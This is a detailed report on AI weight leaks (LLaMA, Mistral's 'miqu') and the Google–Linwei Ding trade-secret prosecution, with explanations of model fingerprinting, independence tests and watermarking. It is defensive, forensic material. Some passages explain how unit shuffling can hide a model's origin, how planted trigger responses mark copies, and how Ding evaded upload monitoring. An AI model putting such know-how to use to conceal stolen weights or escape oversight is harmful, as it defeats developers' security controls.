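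Much of this dispute is about how much LLaMA added to what was already available. Spammers did not need LLaMA to get started, because anyone could download GPT-NeoX, a free model with 20 billion parameters. But LLaMA was considerably better, and little known misuse of weaker models is limited evidence about stronger ones. The absence of known phishing campaigns in early March was even weaker evidence, since the models had been on 4chan for only a few days.

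Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that if people ignore the conditions under which a company shares its work, companies will trust researchers less and release less. This objection to the leak applies even if LLaMA was harmless. EleutherAI had itself published GPT-NeoX, so she was not arguing for secrecy.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the Democratic chair and senior Republican of the Senate subcommittee, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. They put the word "leak" in quotation marks and argued that Meta "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated", given how little it had done to prevent this. They accepted that open models could help researchers find weaknesses and keep a few corporations from dominating AI. They mainly objected that Meta appeared not to have assessed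 the risk before sending out the weights.

The senators also compared LLaMA with ChatGPT. ChatGPT refused to write a note in which someone pretends to be a person's son and begs for money, while LLaMA complied. LLaMA had not gone through the extra training that teaches a chatbot to refuse such requests. This training would have protected the public only slightly after a leak, because users could have undone it.

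They asked Meta to explain by 15 June how it had vetted applicants, how it had protected the weights and what it had done since to track copies. They also asked whether it had considered keeping the model on its own servers, behind an interface or in a restricted environment for researchers. Keeping it there would have addressed the release's central weakness but removed much of the freedom Meta had wanted to give.

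Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, but he reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting that week. It is unclear whether Meta ever sent the senators written answers.

Christopher Manning, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that he did not consider the release of LLaMA an unacceptable risk, because the models were smaller and less capable than those of the leading companies. He preferred regulating how people use AI to limiting who can have it. He also pointed to Falcon, a new 40-billion-parameter model from the United Arab Emirates that he considered better, and concluded that withholding LLaMA would have made little difference. Falcon shows that an American company could not control the supply of such models for long. It is weaker evidence that withholding LLaMA would have made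 little difference in March, when CyberScoop described it as the most powerful language model available to the public.

### From restricted to open release

Six weeks after the letter, on 18 July 2023, Meta released Llama 2 and allowed most businesses to use it commercially. *Meta made its Llama 2 AI model open-source because 'Zuck has balls'* (Barr, 2023) called it "mostly" open source because the licence still had some restrictions. Masad, who had spotted the first leak, thought Zuckerberg had taken a big risk.

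The leak may have influenced the decision by showing how quickly outside programmers would improve a model once they had it. But Meta already had commercial reasons to favour openness, and the senators' letter cites its chief AI scientist as saying that open models were key to its success. Under the new policy an unauthorised copy did Meta much less harm, though a leaker could still spoil an announcement, as happened in 2024 when Llama 3.1 appeared online before its official release. Meta was still publishing the weights of some models in 2026, including Muse Glimmer that August, according to *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* in the Hindustan Times.

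## Mistral's "miqu" model, 2024

Around 28 January 2024, an anonymous user posted a language model called "miqu-1-70b" on Hugging Face without saying who had trained it. Three days later Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the Paris company Mistral, confirmed that the model was his company's and blamed an employee of a customer. As with Meta's LLaMA weights, the leak apparently came from someone with authorised access to a copy. This time the developer had also given the model a watermark, a hidden mark that can show where a copy came from.

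### An unlabelled model

The uploader used the name "Miqu Dev". VentureBeat reported that an anonymous 4chan user, possibly the same person, posted a link to the files that day, and people were soon sharing test results on X.

Miqu Dev's original description of the model, titled *miqu 70b*, is only 491 bytes long. In it, Miqu Dev called the model the "first model in the potential series" and told users to write prompts in Mistral's format. The rest is advice on settings, including a warning not to change the ones that let the model handle about 32,000 tokens of text.

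In *Model*, a discussion on the same page, users speculated about miqu's origin. One suggested it was a "frankenmerge", a model assembled from parts of others. Another thought somebody had trained a model to imitate the answers of Mistral Medium, then the company's best model. Others thought it was Mistral Medium itself, which Mistral offered through a paid online service without publishing the weights. Some suspected Mistral of leaking the model on purpose. This was somewhat plausible because, as The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* notes, the company had first released Mixtral, its strongest open model, as a torrent.

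### Quantisation and what it cost

miqudev's *miqu-1-70b* offered 5-bit, 4-bit and 2-bit files of 48.8, 41.4 and 25.5 GB, but no 16-bit version. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and about 44 GB at 5 bits (70 billion × 5 ÷ 8 bytes). The files are somewhat larger than this calculation suggests because the format gives some weights extra bits and stores scaling numbers for each small block of weights.

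To quantise a weight, software rounds it to one of a short list of values. Five bits allow 32 values. If the weights in a block range from −0.31 to 0.31, those values are 0.02 apart, and the software stores a weight of 0.1374 as 0.13, an error of 0.0074. Two bits allow only four values, about 0.21 apart, so the same weight becomes 0.103, an error of 0.034. Many of these errors cancel out when the model adds up thousands of products, but at very low precision its answers get noticeably worse.

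The 16-bit original, which Mistral had not published, would be needed to measure exactly what the 5-bit copy lost. The loss was probably small, since even the 4-bit file did very well in users' tests. A hobbyist, Nexesenex, made smaller versions from the 5-bit file and published measurements in *Miqu 1 70b*. Perplexity, in the table below, measures how badly a model predicts the next token, so lower is better. HellaSwag is a multiple-choice test of common sense.

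| Version | Perplexity | HellaSwag score |
|---|---|---|
| Nexesenex's 3-bit version | 3.51 | 88.3% |
| Nexesenex's 2-bit version | 3.68 | 86.8% |
| Miqu Dev's 2-bit file | 3.86 | 86.5% |
| Nexesenex's version at under 2 bits | 5.59 | 78.1% |

Nexesenex's 2-bit version slightly outperformed Miqu Dev's, even though it was made from weights that were already quantised. Nexesenex had used sample text to work out which weights most needed precision. The model could fit on a graphics card with 24 GB of memory after further compression, and one user ran a version without a graphics card on a server rented for $30 a month.

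Within days another user, 152334H, converted the 5-bit file back to a 16-bit format. This did not restore the lost detail, since a weight stored as 0.13 is still 0.13 after the conversion. A participant in the *Model* discussion compared it to trying to sharpen a blurry photograph. But the conversion let hobbyists train the model further, because common training software works with 16-bit files.

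It is unclear whether the leaker ever had the full-precision weights. Nexesenex thought Miqu Dev had probably made the 2-bit file from them. But a user in *Might consider attribution*, another discussion on the model's page, claimed that Mistral had given its partners only a quantised version. Neither offered proof.

### How outsiders recognised the model

Users could not compare the files with an official copy, so they relied on indirect clues, some much better than others.

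The name "miqu" was weak evidence that the model came from Mistral. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan, asked whether it stood for "MIstral QUantized", but a prankster could have picked the name to suggest that. It also sounds like Miku, the virtual singer, and somebody later added a video called "miku.mp4" to the description.

The prompt format was also weak evidence. A chat model works best when the user's message appears between the markers it learned in training, so users could check that Mistral's format suited miqu. But the format was public, and anyone training a model on Mistral's answers would have had good reason to use it.

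The model's technical details helped users rule out some possible sources. Its size and perplexity were close to those of the largest Llama 2 model, but its theta, a setting that affects how a model tracks the positions of words, was 1,000,000 instead of Llama 2's usual 10,000. The only other Llama 2 descendants Nexesenex knew of with this value were Meta's Code Llama programming models. The 70-billion-parameter Code Llama was not a plausible source, because it came out a few days after miqu and had a perplexity of at least 5.5, compared with less than 4 for miqu. This was fairly good evidence that miqu was an unusual relative of Llama 2, but it did not point to Mistral.

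Benchmark scores were moderately strong evidence of miqu's origin. On 30 January a user called N8 Programs reported that the 4-bit file scored 83.5 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. According to the post, which TechBriefly (2024) quoted, this was higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4. A user quoted by the software company Second State placed it just behind Mistral Medium on MT-bench, a test of conversation. Few organisations could train such a capable model, so the scores reduced the number of likely sources. But unrelated models can get similar scores, and miqu ranked above Mistral Medium on one test and below it on the other.

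The best evidence before Mensch's statement was a post from 30 January, quoted in Dataconomy (2024). A user called Teortaxes had compared miqu with the version of Mistral Medium on Perplexity Labs, a site for trying out models, and found identically phrased responses. Teortaxes accepted that an imitation might have learned the standard puzzles people use to test models, but thought no prankster would have trained one to match Mistral Medium's wording in Russian too.

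That made a leak much more likely than an imitation, but a few matching answers could not prove it. Someone could have trained an imitation on Mistral Medium's answers in several languages. Two versions of the same model may also phrase many answers identically, so the comparison was better evidence that the models were closely related than that their weights were identical.

Researchers have since developed more systematic ways to identify a model from its answers. *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection* (2025) constructs prompts that make a base model consistently prefer one token to another, then checks whether a suspect model has the same preferences. In tests on five base models and around 700 suspect models, the method identified most of the models derived from the base models and almost never flagged unrelated ones. It also worked on quantised models, but it needs hundreds of prompts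 and either token-level responses or many samples, which a commercial service may not allow.

### Mensch's confirmation

On 31 January Mensch wrote on X that an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" had leaked a quantised and watermarked copy of an old model. Mistral had retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its whole computing cluster, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. The training finished in September 2023, on the day Mistral released its first language model, Mistral 7B.

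Mensch's statement confirmed that Mistral had made the leaked model, but he did not say it was Mistral Medium. Second State reported that many people took the statement as a subtle confirmation that it was, but it could equally mean that miqu was an early version or close relative of Mistral Medium. The statement therefore left open whether Mistral Medium's customers were using the same weights.

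Some later accounts describe the leak as an accident, including Dataconomy and the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), which says that the employee made the model public "inadvertently". Nothing in Mensch's statement supports this. Whoever uploaded three versions under an invented name clearly meant to publish them, although the employee may have given a copy to someone else without expecting it to be published.

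Mistral is not known to have noticed the loss before the upload, so the case belongs under *exposed by publication*. It is also unclear when the employee took the copy. If Mistral distributed the model only after finishing training, the employee could have taken it at any time in the four months before the upload.

### Testing the descent from Llama 2

A year later, researchers at Stanford University tested Mensch's account of the model's origins. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to tell whether two models began training from separate sets of random weights.

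The method works because the order of units in a neural network layer is arbitrary. A programmer can shuffle the units, together with their connections, without changing the model's output. Similar units in two separately trained models should therefore appear in unrelated positions. If one model is derived from the other, its units usually keep their positions, because further training adjusts the weights without reordering the units.

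The researchers match each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then calculate how well the positions agree:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (h(h² − 1))

Here *h* is the number of units, *d* is the difference between the positions of a matched pair, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. In a layer of five units, if every unit matches the one in the same position, each *d* is zero and ρ is 1. If units 1 to 5 match units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, the squared differences add up to 26 and ρ is −0.3, which could easily happen by chance. Real layers have thousands of units, so even fairly weak agreement is unlikely to be a coincidence.

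The final result is a p-value, the probability that unrelated models would agree at least this closely. For Llama 2 70B and miqu, it was about 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the lowest value the researchers' software could record. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1 70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B-32K, gave unremarkable values of 0.571 and 0.539 when compared with Llama 2. The test detected miqu's relationship to Llama 2 even though the copy tested must have come from the quantised files.

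This is very strong evidence that miqu and Llama 2 70B share an origin. The test does not show which came first, but the dates and Mensch's statement leave little doubt that Llama 2 did. The test also cannot show who did the later training, since any company could have started from Llama 2. Only Mensch's admission and the earlier clues connect the model to Mistral.

A thief could hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the units. Zhu and colleagues therefore developed a second test that compares two sets of matches within each layer. Shuffling affects both sets in the same way, so the test can still detect a related model. It does not produce exact p-values, but it correctly separated related from unrelated models in their experiments.

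Researchers have also compared weights to support accusations that the developer has not confirmed. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) compares the statistical distribution of weights in models' attention layers, which determine how a model relates words to one another. Most pairs of models had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, but Huawei's Pangu and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B were much more alike. The paper therefore claims that Pangu derives from Qwen. Reducing billions of weights to a few statistics discards a lot of information, and *Who Built This Model?* (2026) argues that existing methods can fail to distinguish models in many cases.

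### How a watermark can identify a customer

Testing miqu's ancestry could not have shown which customer leaked it, because every customer's copy would descend from Llama 2 in the same way. A developer can tell copies apart only if it makes them different before sending them out.

One way is to make small changes to the weights. A developer might choose a million weights and give each customer a secret sequence of a million plus and minus signs. It raises a weight by 0.001 where the customer's sequence has a plus and lowers it by 0.001 where there is a minus. If a copy leaks, the developer calculates a score for each customer:

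score = average of sign × (leaked weight − original weight)

The sign counts as +1 or −1. For the customer whose copy leaked, every product is 0.001, so the average is also 0.001. For other customers, the signs agree with the changes only about half the time, so the average is close to zero.

A user on miqu's page asked whether the leaker had avoided the watermark by quantising the model. Quantising does not necessarily remove a watermark. In the earlier example, rounding to 5 bits changes a weight by as much as 0.01, ten times the size of the mark, but over a million weights these errors largely cancel and typically shift the average by only about 0.000006. The correct customer's score of roughly 0.001 would still be obvious. Mensch described the leaked copy as both quantised and watermarked.

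*Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) proposes adding random noise to hide the marks among many meaningless differences, so that customers can't find them as easily by comparing their copies. It also gives each user a separate key and reads the watermark from properties of the weights that should remain stable when someone alters the model.

Another approach is to plant a secret response, as the Center for AI Safety suggested after the LLaMA leak. *EmbTracker* (2026) describes a version for organisations that train a model together. Language models represent each token as a list of numbers called an embedding. The developer trains one special embedding that makes the model give a chosen response, then assigns it to a different trigger in each recipient's copy. This takes little extra computing because the developer does not need to retrain the model for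 every recipient.

A developer can check for a planted response in a model on someone else's server, without access to the weights. Either kind of mark has to survive the changes people normally make to models. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) notes that users may quantise a model, set its less important weights to zero or train it on new data.

Mistral did not say which watermarking method it had used, or whether each customer's copy had a different mark. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* distinguishes watermarks that identify a model from those that identify the text it writes, and Mensch's word "watermarked" could refer to either. A mark shared by all the early-access copies would have proved that the model was Mistral's but not which customer had leaked it. Within three days, Mensch evidently believed he knew the source. He may have identified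 the customer from the watermark, but the customer could also have come forward, or Mistral could have given that quantised version to only one company.

Even a different mark for every customer would help only after someone had found a leaked copy, because copying a file does not alert the developer. If the employee had kept the model on a private computer, Mistral might never have known. Like the signed URL in the LLaMA torrent, the mark would normally identify only the recipient, unless the customer had records of who had handled the files or gave each member of staff a separately marked copy.

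### A request for attribution

Mistral's public response was mild. Mensch proposed an edit, titled "Might consider attribution", to miqudev's description of the model, and miqudev accepted it. The new description began with the words "Leaked from", followed by a huge letter M made of text blocks. The repository's file history shows that the description grew from 491 bytes to 8.53 kB, although VentureBeat described the edit as a comment.

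Many users were delighted, and one called it the funniest pull request of all time. Others asked Mensch to release the 16-bit weights, since the model was already public. One user angrily replied that the model was stolen, that Mistral might have had good reasons not to release it, and that the company owed them nothing.

Mistral does not appear to have asked Hugging Face to remove the files. The request in *Ethical issue(s)* came from a user who feared that hosting a leaked model would discourage companies from sharing their work. Others replied that they would upload the model again or share it by torrent. The files were still on the page about a year later.

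Mensch may have been relaxed because the model was old. He used his statement to promote Mistral's next models, saying that the company had made good progress since then and telling readers to "stay tuned". He did not give anyone a licence to use the leaked model. 152334H attached a "NOMERGE license" to the converted copy, but that license could not grant rights that belonged to Mistral. Nexesenex, in *Miqu / Mistral Medium f16 / bf16 weights*, later asked the company to publish the full-precision weights, but there is no known official release.

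Mistral has not publicly named the customer or the employee, and no lawsuit or prosecution over the leak is publicly known. The company may have cut off the customer's access or settled the matter privately.

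## Google and Linwei Ding, 2022 to 2026

From May 2022 Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied confidential documents about the company's AI supercomputers to a private account. He never published them. Google discovered the copying only at the end of December 2023, after he had pitched his own start-up to investors in Beijing. In January 2026 a jury convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. The judge let the theft convictions stand but threw out the espionage convictions, and both Ding and the government are appealing.

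Ding went to trial, although some news reports wrongly state that he pleaded guilty. The trial is one reason much more is known about this case than about the leaks at NovelAI, Meta and Mistral. But most of the detail about how Google found out comes from two indictments, which give the prosecution's version of events.

### What the documents described

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for its data centres, including software that helped graphics processors (GPUs) run AI programs efficiently. His job gave him access to confidential information about the data centres' hardware and software. The US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which replaced an earlier, shorter one, sorts the trade secrets into seven categories, none of which is model weights. The documents described in detail the machines that train Gemini, Google's family of AI models, but nobody could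 have used them to run Gemini itself.

Three categories concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip Google designed for neural networks. A TPU has four main components: one does most of the calculation, one speeds up calculations on sparse data (in which most values are zero), one gives the chip access to its memory, and one lets it exchange data with other TPUs. The documents included internal specifications for all four. They also included designs for the machines and larger systems Google builds from TPUs, and for the software that manages them.

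Two more categories cover Google's GPU systems. Google buys the GPUs from another company, but it designs the machines that hold them and the software that lets thousands of them work together. The last two categories cover the SmartNIC, a network card that takes over communication work from a server's main processor. Google's version contains a component Google designed to move large amounts of data with little delay.

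The US Department of Justice's first *Indictment* (2024) also listed the design of Google's cluster management system, the software that assigns tasks to the chips in a data centre. The later indictment did not list this system separately, but two of its categories included software for dividing work among connected TPUs or GPUs.

Networking and cluster software are valuable because no single chip can train a large model in a reasonable time. Thousands of chips each do part of the calculation and keep exchanging results, and a chip waiting for data does no useful work. If 10,000 chips each spend a fifth of their time waiting, the owner is in effect paying for 2,000 idle chips. A competitor could copy Google's ways of reducing these delays, but it could not use the TPU designs without a factory willing to make the chips.

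### Files, documents and pages

Published totals for the theft vary widely. The first indictment alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 500 files containing confidential information, and the second alleged more than 1,000. After the trial, the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* referred to more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*, a report on a May 2026 hearing, includes the prosecutors' total for everything he transferred.

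| Figure | Where it comes from | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 files | First indictment, March 2024 | Unique files with confidential information |
| More than 1,000 files | Superseding indictment, February 2025 | The same kind of files in the same account |
| 1,255 documents, about 14,000 pages | Prosecutors' total, in Courthouse News | Everything he transferred |
| 105 documents | The case at trial, in Courthouse News | Documents said to contain trade secrets |
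| More than 2,000 pages | Trial evidence, in the US Department of Justice release | Pages of confidential information containing trade secrets |

The number of files probably rose from 500 to 1,000 because investigators had examined more of the account by 2025. Both indictments describe uploads to the same account over the same period, so the increase does not mean that Ding took more after his arrest. The 2,000 pages are probably the 105 documents that prosecutors relied on at trial, which would average about 19 pages each.

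Some of the confusion comes from news reports. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) states that 105 of the 14,000 pages contained trade secrets, apparently mistaking documents for pages. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* presents 500 files as prosecutors' figure at trial, although prosecutors had replaced that figure a year earlier.

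The copying also has two end dates. The indictments date the last upload to 2 May 2023, but the charges cover only the period up to 17 April. Reports that the theft lasted until April or until May can therefore both be right.

### Rongshu, Zhisuan and the investor pitch

Ding made his first upload on 21 May 2022. From 13 June he received emails from the chief executive of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a young Chinese company that planned to develop software to speed up machine learning on GPUs. According to the emails, Rongshu had offered him the post of chief technology officer at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. It is unclear whether he already expected the offer when he began copying.

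Ding was in China from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023 and attended meetings to raise money for Rongshu. In April, Rongshu's chief executive told investors that Ding was its chief technology officer. Ding still worked for Google, and his contract prohibited outside work that competed with its business. He never told Google about Rongshu.

By 30 May 2023, four weeks after his last upload in the main series, Ding had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. Zhisuan proposed to build a cluster management system for training large AI models, similar to the one Google used. Ding could legitimately offer investors his professional experience, but not the documents he had copied.

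Ding applied on Zhisuan's behalf to MiraclePlus, a Chinese programme that funds and advises start-ups. On 20 November he signed an agreement giving a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in exchange for investment. Four days later he pitched Zhisuan at the programme's Demo Day in Beijing. The Wire China's *The Moonlighter* (2026) describes Demo Day as the highlight of a twice-yearly incubator camp.

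On 29 November, Ding sent a company chat group a Zhisuan document that referred to Google's platform of ten thousand chips and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". According to the US Department of Justice, trial evidence showed that he had also told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

### How Google found out

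Google logged employees' network activity, including transfers to file storage services, and both software and analysts checked the logs for signs of malicious activity. An alert was supposed to go off if an employee's badge opened a door in one place while their account connected from another. Google also automatically limited network access for staff travelling to China.

None of this exposed the main series of uploads while it was happening. Ding evaded immediate detection by copying the contents of Google's documents into new files and uploading those instead of the originals.

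On 2 December 2023, while in China, Ding uploaded more files to a second private account. This transfer was apparently much smaller than the earlier ones, but Google did detect it by 8 December, and an investigator questioned him. Ding said he had wanted evidence of his work at Google and did not intend to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and had "permanently deleted and/or destroyed all copies" of Google's non-public information. He did not mention the earlier uploads or either Chinese company.

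On 14 December he booked a one-way flight from San Francisco to Beijing for 7 January. On 26 December he resigned, giving 5 January as his last day.

On or about 29 December, Google learned that Ding had presented himself at the Beijing conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his network access, locked his laptop remotely and searched his network activity history, where it found the uploads from May 2022 to May 2023.

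Investigators also reviewed footage from the entrance to his building. It showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on 4, 6 and 8 December, when he was in China. This employee, an intern according to Mint, told Google that Ding had asked for the scans so that he would seem to be working from his California office. Ding must therefore have been in China when he answered the investigator's questions on 8 December.

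Google's security staff collected Ding's laptop and phone from his home on 4 January 2024. The FBI searched the home on 6 January, the day before his flight, and obtained the contents of both private accounts with a second warrant a week later. The first account still contained the files he had uploaded. Police arrested him on 6 March, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, and the public learned of the case that day.

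Google discovered the main theft after learning of his investor presentation. Its logs supplied the proof, but they had recorded the uploads for a year and a half without anyone recognising them as theft. Google might have made the same discovery after the alert in early December if it had searched his older records then instead of relying on his signed statement. The case therefore belongs under *exposed by use*, while the smaller upload on 2 December was *found by the victim*.

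Ding's resignation may have prompted someone to look into what he had been doing in China. The indictments do not identify who told Google about the presentation or explain why the news took five weeks to arrive. According to the indictments, Google searched the old logs after it learned of the presentation.

According to the US Department of Justice, Ding downloaded the stolen trade secrets to his personal computer less than two weeks before he resigned. He must have done so in the three weeks between the interview and the search, after signing the statement that he no longer had any of Google's information. If Google had found the first account on 8 December, it might have secured the files before he copied them.

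The first upload of the main period went undiscovered for 19 months, and the last for almost eight. Google detected the upload of 2 December within six days. The indictments do not explain the difference. Ding made the December upload from China, which may have attracted attention, but he had also spent much of the main period there.

### Whether widely shared documents can be secret

At the trial, which opened in January 2026, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets, rather than basing their defence on a denial that he had copied them. Lora Krsulich, one of the lawyers, told the jury that prosecutors and Google were turning the company's employment rules into criminal laws. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports that she said a person can be a bad employee without committing a crime.

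The defence pointed out that many of the documents were open to a large number of Google employees and contractors, Infobae reported. It argued that Google would have restricted them much more tightly if it had regarded them as valuable secrets.

Prosecutors replied that Google had taken reasonable measures to protect the information. The superseding indictment lists guards, cameras, badge-controlled doors, two-factor login, monitoring of file transfers, confidentiality agreements and security training. It also alleges that only a subset of employees, whose work related to the subject, could open the documents containing the trade secrets. The two sides' descriptions of access could both be true, because a subset of Google's staff can still be a great many people.

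Wide access within a company does not make information public. If 5,000 engineers can read a chip design but all have promised not to disclose it, competitors may still know nothing about it. The number of people with access matters more to whether the company took reasonable measures to keep the information secret. A company that let every contractor read its chip designs, whatever their job, would have trouble showing that it took such measures.

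Companies also have good reasons to share such documents internally. An engineer writing software for thousands of connected chips needs to know how the chips communicate, and tighter restrictions would slow the work. If the law protected only information that a handful of people could see, companies would have to choose between legal protection and letting their engineers cooperate. The defence would have had a much stronger argument if it had shown that people with no duty of confidentiality could read the documents, or that competitors already knew their contents.

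The lawyers also objected that the government had never identified which portions of each document were secret. A long design document usually mixes confidential details with textbook knowledge. If the prosecution identifies only the whole document, the defence has difficulty proving that the supposedly secret part was already public. In March 2026, when prosecutors opposed Ding's request for an acquittal or a new trial, they called this objection a misunderstanding of the law. MLex's *US DOJ opposes former Google AI engineer Ding's new trial request* (2026) reports that they denied having to identify "particular portions" of the documents. The federal definition of a trade secret includes compilations, so a collection of information can qualify even if some of its parts are public.

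In his closing argument, Grant Fondo, another of Ding's lawyers, said of the files, "He never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them," according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). The prosecution did not have to prove that Ding had used the information, but Fondo's point was still relevant to Ding's intent, since a person who keeps documents for months without using them may never have had a plan for them. The jury could weigh this against what Ding had told investors about copying Google's technology.

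Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that the jury deliberated for three hours. On 29 January it found Ding guilty on all 14 counts, one of theft and one of economic espionage for each of the seven categories. A general guilty verdict does not show what the jurors thought of each argument, but to convict him of theft they had to accept that the documents contained trade secrets.

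Judge Vince Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial on them. In a 29 June order, quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026), he found "overwhelming evidence that Ding intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan" when he uploaded the files. Zhisuan did not yet exist as a company for most or all of that period, but Chhabria wrote that Ding was forming it with a business partner in China.

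Earlier in June he had also rejected a claim that prosecutors improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent, according to Law360. Law360 also reports that in April 2025, while indicating that he would probably let the espionage charges go to trial, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

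The espionage charges depended on whether Ding, when he took the files, intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese state.

Prosecutors had evidence that Ding was interested in working with the Chinese state. In November 2023 he circulated a presentation that cited national policies encouraging AI development. He also applied to a talent programme in Shanghai, one of the schemes that offer money and other incentives to people who bring expertise to China from abroad. In his application he wrote that his product would help China match international standards in computing infrastructure. According to an internal memo from 14 December, Zhisuan intended to sell services to government agencies and universities. The US Department of Justice said the trial evidence showed that he had meant to help two state-controlled entities, one with an AI supercomputer and the other with custom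 chips.

All of this happened after the uploads Ding was charged over, which ended in April 2023. To convict him of espionage, a jury had to infer his intent during the uploads from his plans that autumn, at least five months later. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that Chhabria called this inference a "real stretch" at a hearing in June 2026.

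Casey Boome, one of the prosecutors, argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had conceived the plan as early as May 2022. At the hearing in May 2026, he said it would be remarkable for the court to rule that no rational juror could believe Ding already intended what he was known to have done months later. Jurors may infer a person's earlier intentions from later conduct, and the inference would have been fairly easy if Ding had spent the winter of 2022 negotiating with a ministry. But someone can copy documents to start a business and only later decide that the government would make a good customer. Chhabria thought the evidence gave the jury no basis for ruling out that possibility beyond a reasonable doubt.

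Prosecutors had another answer to the timing problem. In December 2023, when Ding was seeking government business, he downloaded the files from his private account to his own computer. If this download counted as theft, the intention and the theft would coincide. Prosecutor Molly Priedeman described the uploads and the download as "different means of committing the same crime".

Chhabria doubted that a person could steal the same information again by moving it to another device. The law's wording gives prosecutors some support, because it covers downloading as well as uploading. But the prosecution had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft of trade secrets, and Chhabria would not uphold a conviction on a theory the jury had not considered, however the statute was read. Fondo said the government could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

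On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that none of Ding's colleagues in China appeared to be affiliated with the government and that nothing indicated Ding had intended to give it the trade secrets. The evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding had "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

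The ruling therefore did not clear Ding of wanting to do business with the Chinese state. It overturned a conviction that an FBI official, quoted by the US Department of Justice, had called the first on AI-related economic espionage charges.

### The sentence

On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison less one day, followed by two years of supervised release. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) reports that Ding must also pay a $2,500 fine and nearly $190,000 in restitution. Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc* puts the restitution at more than $198,000, but NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* gives more than $189,000, so the higher figure may have two digits transposed.

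Prosecutors had asked for a 70-month sentence, arguing that Ding had carried out a complex theft and tried to hide it, and that his sentence should warn others in Silicon Valley. His lawyers asked for three months of home confinement and emphasised that he had no criminal record. The probation office, which advises the court, recommended no more than six months in prison.

Federal sentencing guidelines suggested zero to six months. The judge had to consider that range but could go higher. For theft, the guidelines depend heavily on the financial loss, which is hard to measure when the owner still has its documents and no competing product has appeared. This probably explains much of the gap between the two sentencing requests. Ding argued that the prosecution's recommendation relied on speculative evidence (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*).

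Chhabria decided that the suggested range did not reflect how serious the crime was. He called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property" and said that Ding had hurt people along the way. By contrast, in his earlier acquittal order he found that the evidence showed something "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Law360 applies that phrase to the theft itself, but it would be easier to reconcile with his later remarks if he meant Ding's attempts to win over the Chinese government.

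Ding apologised before hearing the sentence and said he was afraid of being separated from his son. Soha reported that Ding had 90 days to surrender, which would give him until the end of November.

### Sanctions on Zhisuan and MiraclePlus

On 19 October 2026 the US State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities: Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The sanctions may include freezing the companies' American assets and restricting their access to banks, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. MiraclePlus is much more prominent than Zhisuan. It is the successor to the Chinese branch of Y Combinator, an American start-up programme, and has backed several well-known Chinese technology companies. Lu Qi, a former Microsoft executive, runs it.

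The sanctions rest on the US Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023), which allows the government to penalise foreign persons involved in significant thefts of American trade secrets. The government had first used the law that February, against a Russian businessman and two companies, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

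The State Department accused Zhisuan of having "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" a significant theft that took place on or after 5 January 2023, the day the act became law. Ding had been uploading files for more than seven months before that date, but he continued into the spring. Zhisuan may not have existed until after his last upload, so "benefitted from" is easier to support than "knowingly engaged in". Unlike the espionage charges, the accusation does not require proof that Ding meant to help the Chinese government.

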